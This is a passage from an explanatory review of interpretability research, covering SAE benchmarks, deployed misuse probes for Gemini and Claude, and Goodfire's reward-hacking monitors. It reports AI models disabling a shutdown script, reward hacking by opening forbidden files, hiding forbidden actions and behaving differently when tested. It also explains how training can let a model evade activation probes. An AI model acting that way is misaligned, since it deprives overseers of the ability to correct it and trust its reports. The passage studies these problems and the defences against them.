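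Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. If tracing shows where to intervene, edits should work best where the effect is largest. They found essentially no such relationship. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but always editing the same good layer requires no tracing of individual facts.

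Tracing did help slightly on one variant of the task, in which the edit had to make the model give its original answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did. This variant closely resembles causal tracing itself, which suggests that tracing had measured something real, namely where restoring an activation brings back an answer. Hase and colleagues showed that where to change the weights is a different question.

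### Detecting a concept that is already known

Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that SAE-based probes would detect harmful requests in new kinds of prompt better than ordinary probes would. The prediction was risky, and it failed. The team had reasoned that an ordinary probe might learn quirks of its training examples, such as their length or style, while a classifier built from a few readable features should depend on the concept itself.

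*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on prompts unlike their training data. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on prompts similar to the training data but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with linear probes.

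Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. Probes trained on its reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the activations themselves, so the reconstruction error must have contained something useful about harmful intent.

SAEs might do poorly on a single task by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets and focused on conditions where interpretable features should help, namely few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. To measure the practical benefit of SAE probes, they used validation data to choose the most promising method for each dataset, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set plus SAE probes. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to the set did not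 consistently improve the results.

SAEs at first seemed better at exposing mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods. The two studies are not fully independent, because Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, worked on both. Still, their results agree across so many datasets that bad luck is unlikely to explain them.

### Steering compared with asking

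*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of detecting and steering concepts in two small Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs. For steering, each method had to make a model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f), and the researchers took the harmonic mean:

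score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for text that includes the concept but makes no sense.

The table gives averages over two layers of each model. The detection column gives AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
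| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Bad labels explain most of the SAEs' poor detection, since choosing features with labelled examples nearly closed the gap. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suggest why in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some features respond to a concept in the input and others affect what the model writes, but few do both. When they removed the features that had little effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's later test of similar-looking features supports this, because the texts that activated a feature revealed little about its effect.

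This revises the verdict on SAEs as steering tools, but prompting remains a strong baseline. Prompting also has limits that AxBench does not measure. For example, a developer can't expect a model to believe a prompt that says it is not being tested. This is one reason researchers suppressed test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing its activations.

### Looking for something nobody has named

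Building a probe or a steering vector requires knowing which concept to look for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, although they did worse than probes and steering vectors on known concepts. His team's examples include features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. SAEs helped in a similar way in the harmful-intent experiment, where the few features in an SAE probe helped the team notice misleading correlations in its data.

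The best comparison with other methods comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which tried to explain outcomes such as which of several headlines attracts more clicks. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as recent methods that used only language models, and it needed far less computation. This is evidence that SAEs are useful in practice, but it doesn't support any account of how a language model works, because the SAE was used to analyse a collection of texts.

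Results from 2026 mostly fit this division. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random SAEs that did almost as well as trained ones, and in AuditBench the best black-box tools helped far more than SAEs did. The natural language autoencoder gave a more encouraging result on the first auditing game. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, including a version that averages over turns of a conversation.

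### Has interpretability already improved models?

SAEs are only one family of tools, and Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who co-authored AxBench, thinks sceptics overlook the others. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) lists improvements that he attributes to studying networks' internals. Two of his examples can be checked against published numbers.

The first example comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made pictures of what each layer of a leading network responded to. The first layer mostly detected very fine and very coarse patterns and missed those in between. The second layer showed distortions, which they attributed to the first layer's wide spacing between samples. They reduced the first layer's filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and the spacing from 4 pixels to 2.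 The share of images for which a single network's five best guesses missed the right label fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

This is a good example of a practical payoff, because the diagnosis suggested a specific change and the researchers compared the result with their own copy of the original network. They did not compare the diagnosis with simply trying different filter sizes, which might have led to the same design. But training took around 12 days, so trying a dozen combinations one after another would have taken nearly five months.

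Potts's second example starts from induction heads. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) studied state space models, which process text by updating a running summary instead of using attention. Two earlier models of this kind scored 35.6% and 6.8% on an artificial task based on induction heads. The researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do what these models could not, and it scored 100%. On ordinary web text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the earlier models and 20.6 for a transformer.

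The improvement is real, but it is harder to tell how much interpretability contributed to it. Fu and colleagues also used a test called associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of items and must return the partner of one of them. Researchers had used such tests since at least 2014, years before anyone described induction heads. Seeing state space models fail this older test could have suggested a similar design. Induction heads gave Fu and colleagues a good reason to think this kind of recall mattered in language models, which is a smaller contribution than supplying the design.

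Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability work, and says that all major innovations come from it. With a definition this broad, almost any improvement would support his claim, and the claim doesn't help someone decide whether to pay for circuit tracing or SAEs.

Potts is more critical about safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find or correct the problem. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still could not point to a safety success from interpretability. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

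### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Disappointing results for SAEs helped persuade Nanda's team to change its goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, the team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It does not think a large effect on safety requires near-complete understanding.

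Under the new approach, researchers choose a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star. They then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this recognition in a current model. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, because nobody knew what a slightly lower error would allow them to do.

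The team also asks researchers to try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished solving mathematics problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this explanation directly by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They didn't need any tools for examining the model's internals.

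Nanda's favourite example of useful work on model internals is the one in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. He emphasises that they got a useful result just by subtracting activations on a single pair of prompts, and Google DeepMind adds that SAE features did no better. He also says the method made the safety tests usable again, but this overstates the evidence, because the suppression may also have weakened the model's ethical behaviour.

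### Can a metric crowd out understanding?

Anyone who optimises for a proxy may lose sight of the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly state their intention to lie. It would do well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways that doing well on the proxy could fail to achieve the goal.

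In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that interpretability research is judged both by how well it explains a model and by how much it improves a chosen metric, and that when researchers try to use both standards, the metric displaces understanding. Projects then survive because they beat a baseline, even if they explain nothing. They also require the extra work of dealing with model internals, which black-box methods avoid. In yogesh's example, the natural language autoencoder fails as an explanation because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which statement, and it may fail as a monitor because it can report thoughts the model never had.

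The first half of that criticism is sound, but the second is too strong. The tool helped auditors in a blind game, and editing its descriptions changed a model's answers in the expected direction. It is useful but is not a mechanistic explanation, and yogesh is right that researchers should keep those two claims separate.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Google DeepMind counts a falsifiable prediction derived from an explanation as a proxy task, so it would accept a correct prediction about a model's behaviour even if that prediction had no immediate use. The danger is greater for a team that measures only success rates.

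Another objection is that nobody can foresee the uses of some discoveries. One commenter on the team's announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The commenter worried that safety researchers were giving up on fundamental progress in favour of small improvements. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that people can reduce the risks of AI without first understanding intelligence.

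The history of science cannot settle how much undirected research is worth doing, because people remember the curious researchers who made great discoveries and forget those who found nothing. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They advise exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective task to test whether the findings are true and useful. They acknowledge that two weeks would be too short for some kinds of basic research, but researchers can decide to continue.

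The case for the ambitious programme also depends on how hard complete understanding is. Cammarata argues that complete understanding is closer than people thought because researchers can study neurons directly. If he is right, one reason for the pragmatic turn weakens, but his neuron descriptions would still have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. It had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its practical priorities are to detect misalignment that models do not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

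Lindsey's reasons include Anthropic's need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect future models. They also include the need to investigate recent incidents, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, to learn what a model was "thinking" and which circumstances influenced it.

His remaining argument is that the simple alternative may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only text would miss any reasoning these models leave out of it.

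Suppose reading a model's reasoning catches 95 of 100 harmful actions, and an internal monitor catches 60, including 3 of the 5 that reading misses. The monitor is worse on its own, but adding it raises the total to 98. If the model writes out less of its reasoning and reading catches only 50, a monitor that finds half of the rest adds 25. An internal tool can therefore become more valuable without improving, provided it detects what the written reasoning leaves out.

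That condition still needs testing. When Anthropic investigated the earlier cybersecurity incidents, it trusted written reasoning and follow-up questions more than evidence from model internals. Declining monitorability is a good reason to develop alternatives, but it does not show that the current ones work. Some developers already use probes to monitor models, so new methods also have to outperform those.

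Anthropic still does basic science. Lindsey says the team will continue to study model cognition and generalization, and describes new work that characterises cognition at different levels of abstraction. He also co-authored the J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026. It improves on the Jacobian lens, the tool for finding words that a model might say later. The original lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate version of the lens to each group and learns how much weight to give each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

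According to Anthropic, the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. A model might not write these steps down. This is progress within the method, but to judge the lens's value as a monitor, researchers would need to compare it with linear probes and with readers of the model's written reasoning, on cases where the model left something out.

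## Where are interpretability tools used in production?

AI companies have described their everyday use of probes in more detail than that of any other interpretability tool. Google DeepMind says it has deployed them in Gemini, its main family of language models, and Anthropic has run one on real Claude traffic. In both cases, the aim was to detect people trying to misuse the model. The published accounts come from the companies themselves.

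### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A company can check requests to its language model by having a second model read them. The second model has to process every token from scratch, which could double the cost of running the service if it is as capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A probe avoids most of this work because it uses activations that the first model has already computed.

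Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

probe: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

separate classifier with 4 billion parameters: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The classifier needs about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe. Companies can also combine the two in a cascade, in which the probe checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to the classifier. If the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, the cascade uses an average of 377,000 + 0.055 × 8 billion, or about 440 million operations per token. That is one-eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on everything, and the classifier still accounts for almost all of it.

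These figures leave out the cost of training the probe, which can be high. When Google DeepMind trained one on very long prompts, the cost rose 22-fold because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The researchers compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. All the test sets differed from the training data in some way.

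| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding request | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses an attack in a short prompt | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
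| Misses a known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses an attack rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 20 tokens that each score 10, and 10,000 harmless tokens that each score −1. The average is about −0.98, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The selected probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 10. But a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high score. A variant that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged all of the long attacks and 82% of the long harmless prompts.

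Even a small rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. At its error rates on short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they set the threshold.

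When the probe passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower overall error than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployed probes, but these error rates come from tests rather than live traffic. They also say their techniques do little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

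### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic's system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe follows the model's activations as it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

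In Anthropic's earlier cascade, a small language model did the first check. Replacing it with a probe, along with other changes, cut the system's compute about eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold reduction compared with running one classifier on every exchange, but part of that comes from a more efficient classifier.

The production figures come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial that normally scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The share of traffic flagged wrongly was at most 0.05%, since some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. An earlier version of the system, described in 2025, refused 0.38%.

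To find out what the system misses, Anthropic paid people to attack it. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of any system they tested. But at the rate attackers found weaknesses in the earlier cascade, they would have found one or two in the same number of attempts. The test is therefore better evidence that the new system, which uses less compute, is about as robust as the earlier one than that it is more robust.

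On a separate set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, from attackers whose work had not been used in training, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. Their mistakes also overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier caught more attacks. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

### What does a deployed probe show?

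These systems show that a probe can read a property from a model's activations, even on some kinds of input that the probe was not trained on. As with any probe, this doesn't show how Gemini or Claude recognises an attack, and the developers didn't need to know that to build these systems. Google DeepMind's largest improvement came from a better way of combining scores across tokens, and AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, found another design that worked about as well.

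The main practical benefit of probes is that they make it affordable to monitor every request. A language model that reads the text can do the same job, and does it better on some attacks, but running it on every request is expensive. Anthropic's probe and classifier also made some different errors, which suggests that activations may contain information that is harder to get from the text, though Anthropic did not identify that information.

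### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools to AI developers, uses probes to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50–96% of their attempts at common benchmarks. The company counts a wide range of behaviour as reward hacking, including copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently.

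Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. The company, which is describing its own product, says its probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data.

The title also claims more than a probe can establish. Goodfire cites the internet texts that most activate the direction as evidence that it represents cheating. One is about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. These texts are suggestive, but so were the top examples for random directions in the BERT study.

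Work on smaller models supports the more modest claim that activations contain a usable signal. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three open models on different amounts of reward-hacking data. The scores from its activation-based monitor generally rose with the amount of this data. The monitor's classifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.96 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But GPT-4o judged the written answers, so this comparison cannot show that activations reveal reward hacking that isn't visible in the text.

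### Turning a probe into a reward

Developers can use a monitor to detect when a model is cheating during training. In November 2026, Goodfire's researchers also used the probe's score to change what the model learns (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. One file contained the target, and the instructions told the model not to open it. The prompt also gave a range, and the target was always the lowest number in that range, so the model could earn full marks honestly by noticing the pattern. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each attempt:

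new reward = reward − λ × (M − average M) ÷ standard deviation of M

M is the probe's highest score during the attempt, the average covers a group of 32 attempts, and λ is at most 0.4. Suppose λ is 0.4 and an attempt that opens the file earns a reward of 1, but its M is two standard deviations above average. Its new reward is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. An honest attempt that succeeds on the second try earns 0.9, and if its M is half a standard deviation below average, its new reward is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, so training now favors the honest attempt.

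Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%. With the penalty, the model almost stopped opening it and solved 96–98% of problems honestly. Using a random direction instead of the probe's had no such effect. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on. The ordinarily trained model opened a forbidden solution file in 99% of puzzles, while the penalised models did so in at most 0.4%. However, the baselines did not include the most obvious alternative, penalising the model whenever the log records that it opened the file. The method would be more valuable for cheating that leaves no such record.

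The researchers also used a related penalty on how strongly a model's output depends on a direction. The penalty kept sycophancy from rising during training on preference data in which almost no individual example looked sycophantic. Filtering the data had helped very little.

### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

Training against a probe can reduce its score in two ways:

change in penalty = effect of writing different answers + effect of representing the same answer differently

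Developers want the first effect, but the second is dangerous because the model could keep cheating while its activations no longer trigger the probe. Some researchers therefore think developers should never train on internal signals.

Fel and colleagues tried to keep only the first effect by treating the probe's score as a fixed number when they updated the weights. In another version, they ran the answers through a separate model with frozen weights and took the score from there. They then tested the original probe on recorded attempts. Its balanced accuracy, which would be 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training could act directly on the activations behind the score, but only to 0.87–0.90 when it could not. A new linear probe scored 0.97–0.98 in every case, so the information had moved but was still readable.

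It can also become harder to find. Suppose two properties are each 1 or −1, and a network stores only their product. The product's average is zero whatever the first property is, so a linear probe cannot read that property from it. A later layer with access to the second property can recover the first by multiplying the product by the second. The researchers saw a code of roughly this kind in a small network after repeatedly removing a concept's direction, and a nonlinear probe could still read the concept.

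But retraining a probe requires labelled examples. The researchers had recordings of a kind of cheating they already knew about. If a model started cheating in a new way, developers would not have examples of it. Freezing the model that supplies the score doesn't solve everything either. In an experiment that rewarded harmless answers, long training produced moralising and repeated refusals, which scored well but weren't useful.

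*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports trouble with simple probes. As the models' answers grew longer during training, the models easily evaded probes that averaged activations or read only the last token. The researchers switched to a design from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini.

Goodfire's experiments with language models went up to 32 billion parameters. Booth writes in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The company expects larger models to represent concepts more clearly, but Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether monitoring will still work after this kind of training in such models. Naomi Saphra, a Boston University researcher who commented on a draft of the paper, told Booth that the method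 "could be a breakthrough". She added that its use will depend partly on whether the improvements justify the work of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Goodfire may soon test its tools on much larger models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations to assess its models from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training to find faults and check alignment.

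Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the blogger thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. He also argues that the four agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The criticism matters more if the public is supposed to rely on Goodfire as an independent check than if the aim is to improve OpenAI's models.

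Before this agreement, OpenAI and Goodfire had discussed an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches its models had caused in the summer. Goodfire, which investors had valued at $1.25 billion in February, reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

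OpenAI's interest shows that a leading developer expects interpretability to be worth paying for, but not that it has already worked. Goodfire says it will publish some of what it learns at OpenAI. The most useful result would be a problem in a training run that Goodfire's tools found and OpenAI's other monitors missed.

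## Has interpretability produced discoveries outside AI?

Most findings in mechanistic interpretability are about a network, so researchers can only check them against that network. But some networks model chess, proteins or disease. If researchers find an unfamiliar pattern inside one of these, they can check whether it holds outside the network, and so can chess players and biologists with no stake in the method. The test is demanding because the pattern has to be both real and new to experts.

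### Looking for chess ideas that people do not have

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network still represents many concepts human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

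AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and the method uses both:

1. *Choose positions.* The researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed slightly in strength, and kept positions where they preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions must have developed late in training, so it is probably complex.
2. *Find a direction.* They took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected. They then searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, along which the activations for the preferred continuation score higher at every step. For plans that avoid something, the score has to be lower.
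3. *Find more examples.* They collected other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred continuation from a rejected one.
4. *Test whether the concept is teachable.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. *Test whether it is novel.* They ran the network on human games and on AlphaZero's own games, and extracted the main directions in the activations from each. They then measured how well each set of directions could rebuild v:

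novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a vector only if this number was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both tests.

In the teaching test, earlier versions of AlphaZero improved much more when they trained on a concept's examples than when they trained on a control set of random positions from AlphaZero's games. The vectors therefore seem to group positions that have something in common. The novelty score is less convincing because it is based on human games, and a grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely use it.

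### What did the grandmasters learn?

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster got a different set of three or four concepts and first solved four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

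In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance makes up for the apparent loss of time by weakening the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

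All four grandmasters improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports the last change as 6 points, but its counts give 9. Overall, the success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

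The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper reports a standard error of 0.12. That standard error appears too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and with that much variation the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. It is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker.

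A larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although they think players at this level are less susceptible. They could have tested for this by giving some grandmasters lessons based on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with its earlier versions. Such a group would also have provided a black-box baseline, since these lessons require no concept vectors. Players have long learned from AlphaZero without them, by studying its games.

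The study also counts AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so it measures whether grandmasters learned to choose the same moves, not whether they won more games. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed. They say the study's code and games are proprietary and can't be shared, so outsiders can't repeat the work exactly. Other researchers could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, the open engine in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead.

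### Missing labels in a protein database

Researchers have spent decades recording what parts of proteins and genomes do, so the features found in a biological model can be checked against known answers. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small version of ESM-2, one such model, and compared the SAEs' features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database.

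They scored each match with F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the labelled region) and recall (the share of labelled regions it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One feature activates on only two amino acids in a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never activates outside such regions, so its precision is 1. If every amino acid counts separately, its recall is 0.011 and its F1 score is 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature activated anywhere inside it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable for a feature that is more specific than the label, but it makes high scores easier to get.

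In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label with an F1 score above 0.5. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no feature matched any of the biological labels, although hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. Heap and colleagues had found that average interpretability scores often failed to distinguish trained language models from random ones. The biological labels did distinguish the trained ESM-2 from the shuffled version, so the matches depend on something ESM-2 learned.

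Simon and Zou then looked at the apparent mistakes. One feature activates on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. This suggested that the label was missing from the exception, and InterPro, another database, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. A second feature revealed a missing label for a region called peptidase S1, which other databases listed.

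Records made by others confirmed these predictions. But the predictions were not discoveries, since anyone could have found the missing labels by comparing the databases. Simon and Zou also predict where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, based on a similar protein whose binding sites are known. This third prediction is new, but they say it still needs validation.

Better ways to find such patterns would be useful. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one major database had only about 350 curated patterns as of 2025, because finding them by experiment is slow. Researchers usually locate regions with the same function and align their sequences to see what they share. Simon and Zou compared SAE features with ESM-2's neurons and with the shuffled model, but not with this alignment method, so their results don't show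 that ordinary sequence analysis would have missed the proposed binding sites.

Later work has produced more candidate discoveries. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) studied small antibodies called nanobodies. The model's features associated with heat resistance highlighted amino acids already known to matter, along with others that nobody had characterised. That these others also matter is a hypothesis for a laboratory to test. The researchers still had to interpret each feature by hand.

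### Known biology in a genome model

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, trained on genomes from all domains of life. The Arc Institute developed it with Goodfire and others. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) reports SAE features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, the sites where proteins attach to DNA, and prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA.

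The model had to learn these from DNA sequences alone, which makes the features interesting evidence about what it represents. They are weaker evidence of biological discovery, partly because the researchers started from a known concept and looked for a feature to match it, as Mukherjee explains in *Contrastive feature search*, instead of interpreting a feature they had already found. This method avoids the vague labels that language models often give to features, but it can only find concepts that biologists already have. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public tool covering 100 bacterial genomes, likewise ranks features by how well they match known concepts.

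A separate study, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, found Evo 2's SAE features more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests based on existing human genome annotations. A prophage feature could still help biologists find new prophages in unannotated genomes, but it would count as a payoff only if it beat existing search programs.

Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA with a chosen pattern of accessibility (which stretches a cell's machinery can reach), and report that laboratory experiments confirmed the pattern. But they guided the designs with other predictive models and a search, so the result supports Evo 2 more than the interpretation of its features.

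### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in blood

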